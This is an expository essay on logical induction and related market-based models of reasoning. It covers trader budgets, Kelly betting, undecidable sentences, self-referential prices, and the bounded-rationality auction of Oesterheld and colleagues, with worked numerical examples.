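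The pool contains every efficient strategy, including close imitations of Kelly bettors. (A true Kelly bettor's order would grow without limit as the price neared 0 or 1, which the rules for orders do not allow.) With these imitations in the pool, the Kelly bound holds almost unchanged for questions that settle before the next bet. If an imitation is number k on the list, the market's cumulative log loss from day k on exceeds the imitation's by at most about log(3 × 2^(k+1)).

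### A different fortune in each world

Every trader in the coin market has a definite share of the wealth after each toss, but a trader's wealth in logical induction depends on which sentences are true, which the reasoner may not know yet.

Suppose A and B each have a dollar, and A buys one share of an unproved sentence from B for 50 cents. A now has $1.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and 50 cents in the others, and B has the reverse. Budgeter checks each new order against every plausible world, so A and B can each risk only 50 cents on an unrelated sentence, even though they have $2 between them in every world. But A could risk up to $1.50 on an order that loses money only if the first sentence is true. If Budgeter instead valued the open bet at its current price, as in the Kelly market with unsettled bets, A and B would each still have a dollar.

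A trader who buys shares in a sentence and resells them at a higher price, as in the proof that prices converge, makes a definite profit even if the sentence is false. A trader can therefore gain by being the first to make a mistake, as in the basketball example.

Because shares differ between worlds, the economists' definitions of vanishing and dominating don't apply directly. The closest thing to vanishing happens to a trader whose possible losses keep growing. Once such a trader has been $10 behind in some plausible world, the copies still trading are ones that together started with only about 0.6 percent of its money. The other copies never trade again, whereas a nearly ruined Kelly bettor can recover if its forecasts improve. A trader who stops trading, however, keeps forever whatever it has settled, so survival is weak evidence of accuracy.

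### What disappears when nobody spends

Traders in logical induction do not consume anything or choose how much to save, so accurate traders avoid several of the ways they lost wealth in the economic models. A patient trader with wrong beliefs cannot outlast an impatient one with correct beliefs, and an optimist cannot gain by saving more. Total wealth also never reaches $3, which rules out the unlimited growth that can favor traders with wrong beliefs in an economy.

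Traders do not pay for information either. A program that runs for n¹⁰ steps before placing its order on day n keeps as much of its winnings as one that reads a single price. The reasoner does the computation for both, because it has to run them.

A trader can bet on any sentence and on any combination built with "and", "or" and "not", so missing bets are mostly not a problem. The pessimists and optimists who survived in incomplete markets did so because nobody could bet against their particular mistake. The one remaining restriction is that orders must change continuously with prices.

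Without saving, however, a trader cannot make up for badly sized bets the way the bold trader did in the economists' coin example. A trader who sizes bets badly could then lose money even with the best forecasts in the market.

### Good forecasts and bad stakes

Suppose a trader can pick out sentences that cost 50 cents and are true 60 percent of the time. Like Kelly's gambler, it does best by staking a fifth of its wealth, which raises its log wealth by an average of 0.020 per bet. If it stakes half, its log wealth falls by an average of about 0.034 per bet. The pool contains both strategies as separate programs. The program that stakes half loses nearly everything, but the forecast still influences prices through the one that stakes a fifth.

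The drawback of this solution is that the cautious program may come later on the list. If it comes ten places later, it starts with about a thousandth as much money, and at 0.020 per bet it needs about 340 bets to make up the difference. Bet sizing therefore still matters in logical induction, but mainly because it can delay the correction of a price.

Budgets also protect traders from bad luck. Suppose the trader stakes $1 on each bet, and each bet settles before the next. Its copy with a budget of $1 stops after one bet, because until that bet settles, the budget is lost in some plausible world. A copy with a budget of $11 has about a 1.7 percent chance of ever being blocked, and one with a budget of $21 has about a 0.03 percent chance. Each extra dollar of budget halves a copy's weight, so the safest copies have the least influence, but the existence proof needs only one copy that Budgeter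 never restrains.

### Lucky traders and poor ones

An infinite pool of traders includes some that guess correctly by luck. If about a million equally rich traders each bet everything on a different sequence of 20 coin tosses, one of them will certainly end up with all the money. Logical induction prevents this by starting later traders with less. All the traders after the 20th start with a combined wealth of about two millionths of a dollar. If prices are fair and outcomes are random, a group's wealth has at most a 1/M chance of ever growing to M times its starting value, so these traders have at most about a two-in-a-million chance of ever holding a dollar between them.

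The order of the list is arbitrary, though, so a program with a lucky guess may come third and have 25 cents to bet with. If its guess keeps succeeding, the program will influence prices for a while. The weights limit the total effect of luck, but a program's weight doesn't depend on whether it is lucky or good.

A trader with a small weight can still have a large influence on prices in logical induction. In a Kelly market, a small weight means a small influence because everyone bets on every outcome, but in logical induction most traders may ignore a given sentence. If trader 100 is the only one trading some obscure sentence, and it buys below 70 cents and sells above, MarketMaker has to set the price near 70 cents, however little money the trader has. MarketMaker can ignore the order only while the order's possible gain is below the daily tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which soon becomes tiny.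 Poor traders could also move prices in the economists' models, but there they did so by betting on outcomes that would leave everyone else with almost nothing.

### Traders with no opinion

The economists' survival index is calculated from a trader's beliefs, so it applies only to traders that have them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which exactly three of every seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which three. If each sentence costs 40 cents, a trader can buy all seven for $2.80 and be sure of receiving $3 once the process has proved enough. The trader needs no belief about any individual sentence to do this, so its relative entropy is undefined. A logical inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3, even while new theorems move individual prices.

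In the Kelly market this trader would find no arbitrage, because all the bettors' beliefs obey the laws of probability, and so the prices do too. In logical induction, this kind of arbitrage brings prices into line with those laws. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it one of the main differences from standard methods of combining experts, which require each expert to make predictions. A trader here can contribute just a single logical relationship. Once prices satisfy that relationship, the trader stops earning and spending, so it still has money to trade with if they stop satisfying it.

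### Bets that stay open

An investor who is right about everything can still run out of money if the bets take too long to settle. The traders in the proofs deal with this by limiting how much they have at stake. The one that profits from underpriced theorems never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If it already holds 0.6 of a share in an unsettled sentence, it buys at most 0.4 of a share in the next underpriced one, and once it holds a full share, it buys nothing more until something settles.

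A more general trader in the paper runs many schemes at once, each guaranteed to profit eventually. Suppose a scheme trades 100 shares in all and eventually gains at least $30. The trader counts the scheme as matured once it has traded at least 90 of the shares and its holdings are worth at least $20 in every plausible world. The remaining trades can lose at most $10, which guarantees a profit of at least $10. The trader scales down new schemes to keep the total size of the unmatured ones within a fixed limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove that if an efficient method keeps finding schemes with a guaranteed rate of return, the number of shares those schemes trade must shrink to zero.

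The definition of exploitation does not account for how long bets take to settle, but a price can stay wrong while every trader who has noticed the error waits for an earlier bet to settle. This delay does not arise in the survival theorems, because their bets settle every round.

Delay also makes it harder to judge a forecast by its record. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of sentences, each ten times larger than the last. The sentences in a group are either all true or all false, depending on whether one very remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict these digits, the right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if the group of a million sentences turns out to be true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are true. If the next group of ten million is false, the figure drops to 10 percent or less. The 50-cent prices look badly wrong both times, although no efficient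 trader could have improved on them.

A trader that bought every sentence in these groups would in effect be making ever larger bets on single coin tosses, and its possible losses would have no limit. A trader that holds a limited number of unsettled shares bets about the same amount on each digit, and for that trader the sentences behave like tosses of a fair coin. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to define when such a sequence looks random, and prove that a logical inductor's prices for it approach 50 cents.

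### Sentences that never settle

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, so a bet on its consistency stays open forever. A logical inductor's price for "arithmetic is consistent" approaches a limit strictly between $0 and $1. A trader who buys the sentence never collects, because it is always false in some plausible worlds, and the money stays tied up. Traders who trust arithmetic can still earn money on bounded versions of the sentence, which do settle. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches a dollar as n grows.

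Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of every undecidable sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that it can be close to 0 or 1 only if the sentence is complicated. The limiting price is at least

C × 2^(−κ),

where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The same margin applies below 1. So if one sentence takes ten more bits to describe than another, its guaranteed minimum price is about a thousandth as high.

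Between these bounds, the price can depend on who started with more money. Suppose a simplified market has only two Kelly bettors, who give an undecidable sentence probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first starts with a dollar and the second with 50 cents, the price is about 57 cents. If they swap places on the list, and so swap starting amounts, it is about 43 cents. The sentence is never proved or disproved, so this bet never moves money between them and the difference lasts forever. In Bayesian terms, no evidence ever updates the prior. The economists' theorems, in which starting wealth stops mattering in the long run, do not cover this case.

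### Strategies as well as beliefs

A Kelly bettor's starting wealth corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis. In logical induction, the starting weight belongs to a program, which combines an opinion about a sentence with a way of betting on it. One objection is that it is unclear what confidence in a way of betting means for someone who only wants to know whether the sentence is true.

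The choice of strategy can change the price a great deal. In the earlier example of a combined order, A valued a sentence at 80 cents and B valued it at 20, and the price was 60 cents. If B doubles all its orders, the price falls to 50 cents, although neither valuation has changed. Suppose instead that each trader buys a full share when the price is more than a cent below its valuation, and sells a full share when the price is more than a cent above. At every price between 21 and 79 cents, A buys one share and B sells one. All of these prices balance the market, and MarketMaker posts whichever it finds first.

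Another trader can break the tie. If C orders 0.3 − p shares, the only price in that range that balances the market is 30 cents, even if C's order is a thousand times smaller. The real pool contains traders with many different orders, so a wide range of possible prices is unlikely to last. But then the price depends on the details of a small order and not on the strongly held opinions of A and B.

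Differences in betting style matter less over time for sentences that settle, since a trader who notices a persistent error can profit from it. Undecidable sentences are never corrected this way, so these differences can affect their prices permanently. Looking only at the limit may also hide effects over shorter periods. The pool contains traders who switch from buying to selling over narrower and narrower price ranges, but only finitely many of them are active on any given day. A reasoner that set one fixed maximum steepness for all traders, so that they could only switch gradually, might behave differently.

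### Every unexploitable set of prices fits some market

The algorithm turns a market of traders into prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Conversely, given any such prices, we can construct a market that contains all the efficient traders and produces those prices.

The construction adds one trader, M, who takes the other side of everyone else's combined order. If the others want to buy 0.3 shares of a sentence at its given price of 60 cents, M sells them 0.3 shares. To make MarketMaker choose 60 cents, M also orders 0.6 − p shares, where p is the price in dollars. This order is zero at 60 cents but unbalances the market at any other price.

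Without the budgets, this would work for any prices, including absurd ones. M loses whatever the other traders gain, so if one of them could exploit the prices, M's possible losses would grow without limit and M would run out of money whatever its budget. If the prices are unexploitable, each trader's gains have a limit, and M can avoid running out of money with a large enough budget.

With infinitely many traders, limits on each trader's gains do not guarantee a limit on the total. If trader k gained 4^k dollars and had a weight of 2^(−k), the scaled gains would add up to infinity. Giving low enough starting weights to the traders with larger possible gains limits the total. The converse therefore holds for suitable starting weights, but not necessarily for the ones in the original algorithm.

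M needs the prices in advance, and it may need far more computing time than the efficient traders and a much larger budget than all of them together. So the argument shows that a market can reproduce any unexploitable prices, but not that the reasoner arrived at them by running a market. In an extreme case, M contains all the reasoning, and the wealth of the other traders explains almost nothing about the prices.

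### Sentences about their own price

The survival theorems assume that bets do not affect outcomes, as with rain or a coin toss. A sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents" breaks that assumption, because no trader can know whether it is true until the reasoner posts the price.

A logical inductor's prices for a daily sequence of such sentences approach the threshold in the sentences, a result called the paradox resistance theorem. Suppose the threshold is 80 cents. If the price is below 79 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days are true. A trader can buy gradually as the price falls below 80 cents, wait until the process works out what the price was, and gain more than 20 cents on every share. If the price is above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can sell in the same way and gain more than 80 cents a share. Either trader could exploit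 the market by limiting its open bets, so the price can be outside the range from 79 to 81 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any narrower range around the threshold.

The price cannot stay at exactly 80 cents either. Every sentence would then be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would gain 80 cents each time. Such sellers push the price slightly below 80 cents, which makes the sentence true, and they lose about 20 cents a share. Buying or selling every day breaks even when four fifths of the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the fraction of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent and, if it converges, converges to 80 percent.

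*Logical Induction* illustrates this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that you will, your probability is too high for the claim to be true, and if you become confident that you won't, it is low enough to make the claim true. You end up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it. An economist could not rank traders in advance by how accurate their beliefs about such a claim are, because the claim has no true probability independent of the price.

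## Auctions that choose actions instead of prices

A reasoner could choose actions by using a logical inductor's prices to estimate the payoff of each option and taking the one with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this can fail even in a trivial choice. Every day an agent takes either 5 or 10 dollars, for a utility of 0.5 or 1. Traders place conditional bets on the utility of each option, and bets on the option the agent doesn't take are void.

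Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth. It bets until the market estimates a utility of 0.5 for taking the 5 and about 0 for taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bet on the 5 was accurate and its absurd bet on the 10 is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same every day. The agent could occasionally choose at random to test such bets, but Garrabrant notes that one random choice may be disastrous, and a random choice may have different consequences from a deliberate one, for instance if someone is trying to predict the agent.

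Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the betting market with an auction for the right to choose.

### Promises and tests

In this theory, a decision problem is a finite set of options. Each round the agent faces a new problem, estimates the reward it will get, picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

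A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each round and promises a reward for taking it. The designer chooses which hypotheses to consider, typically all those computable within some time limit.

A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two requirements. First, it must not overestimate in the long run, which means that the average of its estimates minus its rewards may not stay above zero. The second requirement concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test such a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and may keep rejecting it only if its record

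Σ (reward − promise), summed over the tests,

falls without limit.

Although each requirement is weak on its own, together they strongly constrain the agent's choices. Suppose that in round t one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount x, which changes from round to round. If a hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises x, the promised amount is always paid, so the hypothesis's record never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average and its record rises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn what it estimates, which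 requires taking the digit in nearly all rounds where x is below 0.5 and the known amount in nearly all rounds where x is above 0.5.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA from a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. Then the accounts change:

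winner's new wealth = old wealth − bid + reward + allowance,

any other hypothesis's new wealth = old wealth + allowance.

In the paper's short sketch, the winning hypothesis pays the amount it promised, but in the full proof it pays only its bid. Because its bid never exceeds its wealth, the hypothesis cannot go into debt.

In one example, the option left always gives a reward of 0.6 and the option right always gives 0.2. One hypothesis recommends left and accurately promises 0.6. The other recommends right and promises 0.9. Each has already built up a wealth of 1, and the allowance is 0.05 a round.

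| Round | Accurate hypothesis bids | Over-promiser bids | Agent takes | Reward | Accurate hypothesis's new wealth | Over-promiser's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | right | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | left | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | left | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.45 |

The over-promiser wins the first round and loses 0.70, not counting the allowance. It still promises 0.9 in the second round but can bid only 0.35. The accurate hypothesis pays 0.60 and receives 0.60 when it wins, so it makes no profit.

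The agent also cannot overestimate for long. All the wealth in the system comes from allowances and rewards, and only the winning bids, which are also the agent's estimates, reduce it. Since no account is ever negative, the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the total allowance paid so far.

### What the allowance does

Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit over time, but the average allowance per round, summed over all hypotheses, must shrink to zero. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues give hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. Over the first 10,000 rounds, all the allowances total about 16, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.0016 a round on average.

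If the allowance in the example stayed at 0.05, the over-promiser would win again by round 8, and then about every eight or nine rounds forever. With a shrinking allowance it keeps winning, but less and less often. After each later win it has about 0.2 left and must save another 0.4 to outbid its rival. If it is first on the list, with an allowance of 1/t in round t, it might win near rounds 100, 150 and 220, with each round number about 1.5 times the previous one.

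A hypothesis that was unlucky early or becomes accurate only later gets the same chance to return. A ruined trader in a betting market has no such income, and in logical induction a copy that has used up its budget never trades again. The closest parallel is the regularized Bayesian update, which keeps adding a little weight to every model.

A single win can give a good hypothesis enough wealth to keep bidding the full amount it promises. Suppose a third option pays 0.8, and a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.8 has saved 0.61. It wins with a bid of 0.61, receives 0.8, and can then bid 0.8 every round. A poor Kelly bettor with accurate beliefs needs many rounds to move the price this far, because its influence is proportional to its wealth. In the auction, wealth only limits bids, and since no promise can exceed 1, any wealth above 1 is only a reserve against future losses.

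However, the first win can take a very long time. If this hypothesis is tenth on the list, its allowance is 1/(100t), and it needs more than 10²⁵ rounds to save 0.6. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also meets both conditions and shortens the wait to roughly a thousand rounds. But it raises the limit on the agent's total overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 16 to about 330, or 0.033 a round. The definition of a BRIA concerns only the long run, so it gives no reason to prefer one schedule to the other.

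### The cost of running it

Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses, and each takes time of order g(t) to compute in round t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an auction can then produce a BRIA in time of order g(t) × q(t), where q is any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. Hypothesis i gets no money from the auction until after round i, so only finitely many hypotheses have money at any time. The auction only has to compare the bids of those hypotheses, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders.

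Without the extra factor q, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would repeatedly promise more than the agent's estimate, but the agent would never test it. So no BRIA can run within the time limit it sets for its hypotheses, provided that in infinitely many rounds it has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

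### What the agents learn

A BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average guaranteed minimum if, in every round, it can quickly identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward and quickly compute that minimum. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the guaranteed minimum. It follows that nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can decline to bet. A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are random, or look random to anyone with the BRIA's computing power. The BRIA learns to earn at least their average payoff.

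These results hold even when rewards depend on what the agent chooses. In one of the paper's examples, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values would choose the better option, but choosing either one makes the other better. The puzzle resembles the sentence about its own price. A BRIA gets 0.5 whenever it takes the first option and 0 whenever it takes the second, so it learns to take the first in nearly every round.

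This agent does badly by the standard of regret, because whichever option it took, the other would have paid 0.5 more. An agent that can randomize can avoid such regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns a third as much, 0.25, with no regret. A BRIA that doesn't randomize learns to take the first option, though philosophers disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem.

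### Playing games

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other. In the long run, each earns on average at least what its safest fixed strategy guarantees. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than this guaranteed amount, some pair of BRIAs converges to play arbitrarily close to that pattern.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the safest strategy and guarantees a player at least 0.3. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in nearly every round. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, learners that minimize regret always end up defecting.

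The proof depends on when the tests take place. Both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in, say, nine rounds out of ten. In the remaining rounds, picked at random, one agent tests its hypotheses while the other chooses the action that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.9 gets only 0.3 when tested, so its record falls by 0.6 each time. The agent never tests it in an ordinary round, when defecting would have earned the promised reward.

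This construction satisfies the definition of a BRIA, but the two agents coordinate their testing and don't use the auction. The theorem therefore shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but it doesn't show that two auctions running independently would. It also allows pairs that defect almost all the time.

### Options nobody takes

Each result in the auction affects only the winner's wealth, whereas in a market of Kelly bettors it changes the wealth of every trader who disagreed with the price. A hypothesis that accurately promises 0.2 for the right-hand option never outbids one that promises 0.6 for the left, so it earns only its allowance, just as it would if it inaccurately promised 0.1. A BRIA can therefore choose well without learning the value of the options it doesn't choose.

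This removes the obstacle that Garrabrant described, as *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* points out. The rich trader kept its wealth because nobody ever tested its pessimism about the 10 dollars. In the auction, pessimism about an option amounts to a low bid, which loses to higher bids. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises a utility of 1 eventually saves enough to win, and then delivers it. A rich rival could hold it off only by bidding more than the 5 is worth, and would lose money every time it won. Exploration is still dangerous, though, because the auction never stops testing hypotheses that over-promise. The tests become rarer, but a single one could be disastrous if the option is bad enough.

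*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains why hypotheses should be rewarded only for promised reward. It considers someone who asks an expert for advice, always follows it, and pays the expert according to the result. A payment rule that gives the expert no reason to recommend a worse action cannot also strictly reward accuracy about anything except the recommended action's expected value. Suppose the best action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action has a certain outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 0.5 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. The rule also must not let the expert profit from a bad result. The auction meets both conditions, since the winner in effect buys the reward at the price it bid and no hypothesis can bet against it.

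The person deciding can reward forecasts about every option by choosing at random, giving each option some chance. The score for the chosen option must then be divided by the probability of choosing it, so a forecast about an option with a 1 percent chance has its score multiplied by 100 if that option is chosen. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, such as scoring forecasts against a proxy or against something observable before the decision.

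Identifying who knows the most can also conflict with making good decisions. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that acts and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the results of the government's actions, and each side cares only about being judged the better informed. If both choose at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed side. But with two options, no such rule can also guarantee more than half the welfare the government could have achieved, which is no better than choosing at random. Under Babichenko's rule, a government that knows the options yield 9 and 1 takes the better one only a tenth of the time. The auction avoids this conflict because it pays hypotheses for rewards and doesn't rank them by how well informed they are.

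### Plans with several steps

A BRIA considers only the reward of the current round, but researchers had tried markets on longer tasks well before this theory. Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) proposed the "Hayek Machine", which learned to solve more complex simulated block-stacking problems than any earlier learning algorithm. More recently, the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* described a group of AI agents that coordinate through bidding and rewards. The group generally performed worse when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction.

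Extending the BRIA auction to plans raises the question of whether a bidder who has bought a plan must sell it to a higher bidder halfway through. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* finds problems with both rules. If owners can refuse to sell, a bidder who starts rich can buy up rewards far into the future and use the income to keep other bidders out.

If owners must sell, another bidder can take their gains. In the essay's example, an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails, so it is worth 10 on average. A sensible bidder pays 10. After heads, a "hyena" forces a sale at just over 10, and after tails it leaves the sensible bidder with the 5. The sensible bidder loses money because it gets back only about 7.5 on average. If it expects a forced sale at whatever price it paid, it breaks even only by bidding 5. The agent may then choose a worse action that attracts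 a higher bid. Competition between several hyenas would help, because they would bid the price after heads up toward 15.

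## Whether wealth dynamics suit an idealized reasoner

Market models of reasoning combine the claim that an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should have beliefs that no fast betting strategy can exploit with the claim that it should reach those beliefs by letting traders compete for wealth. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, so the second needs its own arguments.

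### The standard doesn't require a market

The logical induction criterion applies only to prices. Garrabrant and colleagues count any computable price sequence that meets the criterion as a logical inductor, however the reasoner arrived at the prices. The trader M from the earlier construction can make any such prices look like the output of a market, but M must already have them.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. If we replace a logical inductor's first billion days of prices with random numbers, the result is still a logical inductor. To see why, suppose some trader could exploit the altered prices. Another trader could then exploit the original ones by starting after the first billion days and trading as if the random prices had been real. So a reasoner could meet the criterion even if its prices were random for longer than anyone will ever use it.

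A Kelly market averages opinions, but the average of two unexploitable reasoners can be exploitable. Suppose that finding out whether each sentence in a sequence is true takes a long calculation, so the sequence looks like coin tosses to every efficient trader. One reasoner prices every sentence near 50 cents. Another does the calculation and prices each near zero or a dollar. No efficient trader can exploit either of them. But their average price is near 25 cents for a false sentence and near 75 cents for a true one, so a trader can tell from the price which sentences are true and gain about 25 cents a share.

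Competition doesn't guarantee unexploitable prices either. In the market of two Kelly bettors whose probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8, the price settled at 0.8, although the true chance was 0.6. An outsider who sold one share before every toss would gain an average of 20 cents a toss as long as the price stayed there.

### What competition offers

Logical induction is usually compared with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor gives weight to every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, with more weight on simpler hypotheses, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Because Kelly betting reproduces Bayes' rule, we can describe the predictor as a Kelly market in which each hypothesis is a trader, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves that trader's starting wealth.

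No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that statistics and machine learning often use its basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity. They hope that logical induction will provide a similar scheme for logic. They also prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, and that the reverse does not hold.

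Solomonoff's hypotheses have to predict every observation, whereas a trader can bet on one kind of question and ignore the rest. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) considered a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are hard to predict, and argued that Solomonoff's method would learn the pattern in the even bits. Scott Garrabrant replied in the comments that if it does, this is because of which hypotheses the method includes, not how it combines them. A hypothesis could gain weight by predicting the odd bits, lose some of it on a bad forecast of an even bit, and then gain it back.

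A market with two Kelly bettors who start with equal wealth shows the problem. One is certain that the even-numbered bits are all 1 and gives each odd-numbered bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. The other knows all the odd bits but treats the even ones as coin tosses. Each odd bit doubles the second trader's wealth relative to the first's, and each even bit halves it again. The price of "the next bit is 1" is therefore two thirds before every even bit, although one trader is certain of the answer.

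Suppose we add a third trader with the same starting wealth, who bets only on the even bits and always on 1. The bound for Kelly markets, which also covers traders who sit out some rounds, then limits the market's total log loss on the even bits to log 3, so the price on those bits must approach a dollar. In logical induction, the designer doesn't have to think of this specialist, because the pool already contains every efficient betting rule.

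cousin_it objected that the problem affects Bayesian reasoning in general and not just Solomonoff's version. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the reasoner's prior gives the real world a probability of zero. A reasoner with limited computing power is usually in that position with mathematics, because no hypothesis it can run gets all of mathematics right.

Logical induction can combine specialists even if none of them has access to the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine numbering the basic sentences of arithmetic and connecting their algorithm to a theorem prover. The algorithm then receives only reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", yet it develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic.

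### Theories that leave most questions open

In a 2026 online discussion about how science works, some participants argued that traders resemble scientific theories more closely than Bayesian hypotheses do. The law of conservation of energy, for example, has no implications for the half-life of tritium. A Bayesian would have to combine the law with assumptions about everything else before it could count as a hypothesis, whereas a trader can bet only on questions about energy. Two such traders can both be right, so they don't have to compete for a fixed total of probability.

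The comparison works less well for evidence already known. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's equations before Einstein explained why, and the explanation counted strongly in favor of general relativity. In logical induction, a trader that enters on day 1,000 gets no such credit, even if it would have predicted the previous 999 days perfectly, because its starting money depends only on its place on the list.

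In a Kelly market, a designer could fix this by calculating what the newcomer would have earned, since the ratio of two traders' wealth depends only on the probabilities they gave. In logical induction, the newcomer's orders would have changed the earlier prices, so the designer would have to run the whole market again. The designer also has a reason to be less generous to newcomers, since someone may have built a newcomer's theory to fit the old data. Solomonoff's method guards against this by giving complicated hypotheses less weight from the start.

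Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to this problem. Logical inductors get better over time at finding patterns in old data, but they "invent" theories by going through every efficient program in turn.

### Odds as the basic unit of belief

Some forum writers go further and treat betting odds as more basic than probabilities. They hold that the odds at which someone would bet are the belief, and that a probability is a summary that works only in simple cases. The Dutch book argument, by contrast, usually derives probabilities from bets and then treats those probabilities as the person's beliefs.

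A probability leaves out several things that odds can include. A person might buy a share at 40 cents or less, sell one at 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. They might also change their price after a large order. If two friends give a claim probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, both would gladly bet at any price in between, but their probabilities don't determine which price to use or how much to stake. This makes it less strange that logical induction gives its starting weights to betting programs rather than to opinions.

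In *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2017) was more skeptical about putting numbers on beliefs, because any numbers people reported would be inconsistent with many of the logical connections they know between claims. A commenter replied that a person's actual beliefs are their betting odds at each moment, however messy, and that noticing a connection is just another reason to update.

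In the commenter's example, someone gives a probability of 98 percent to each of two claims, that California will be a US state in 2100 and that the United States will exist in 2100, and treats them as independent. They then notice that the first implies the second, and rule out the case where California is a US state but the United States does not exist. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the first claim to 97.96 percent and raises that of the second to 99.96 percent.

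nostalgebraist tried the same method on longer chains, in which each claim implies the next. With ten claims that all start at 70 percent, the last one ends up at 99.988 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the world. The commenter answered that a one-sided selection of facts will mislead any method that treats the selection as impartial.

A market reacts differently to the same discovery. A trader who knows only that California's statehood implies the country's existence can sell shares in "California is a state and the country doesn't exist", which cost about 2 cents, until their price falls to zero. Both original claims can then stay at 98 cents without breaking the laws of probability. Similarly, ten claims in a chain can all stay at 70 cents. Bayes' rule gives a single answer by arbitrarily assuming independence, whereas the market's prices for the original claims need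 not change until some trader has a reason to move them.

### Guarantees without a date

Logical inductors eventually give every theorem a price near a dollar, but no program can compute how long this will take. Suppose a program could. Given a sentence and a level such as 99 cents, it would output a day after which the price stays above that level if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a missed deadline at 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. A missed deadline would show that the sentence is unprovable.

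If the sentence is provable, the first search finds the proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below a dollar, so it eventually misses one of the deadlines and the second search ends. Together, the two searches would decide whether the sentence is provable. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the program that names the deadlines cannot exist.

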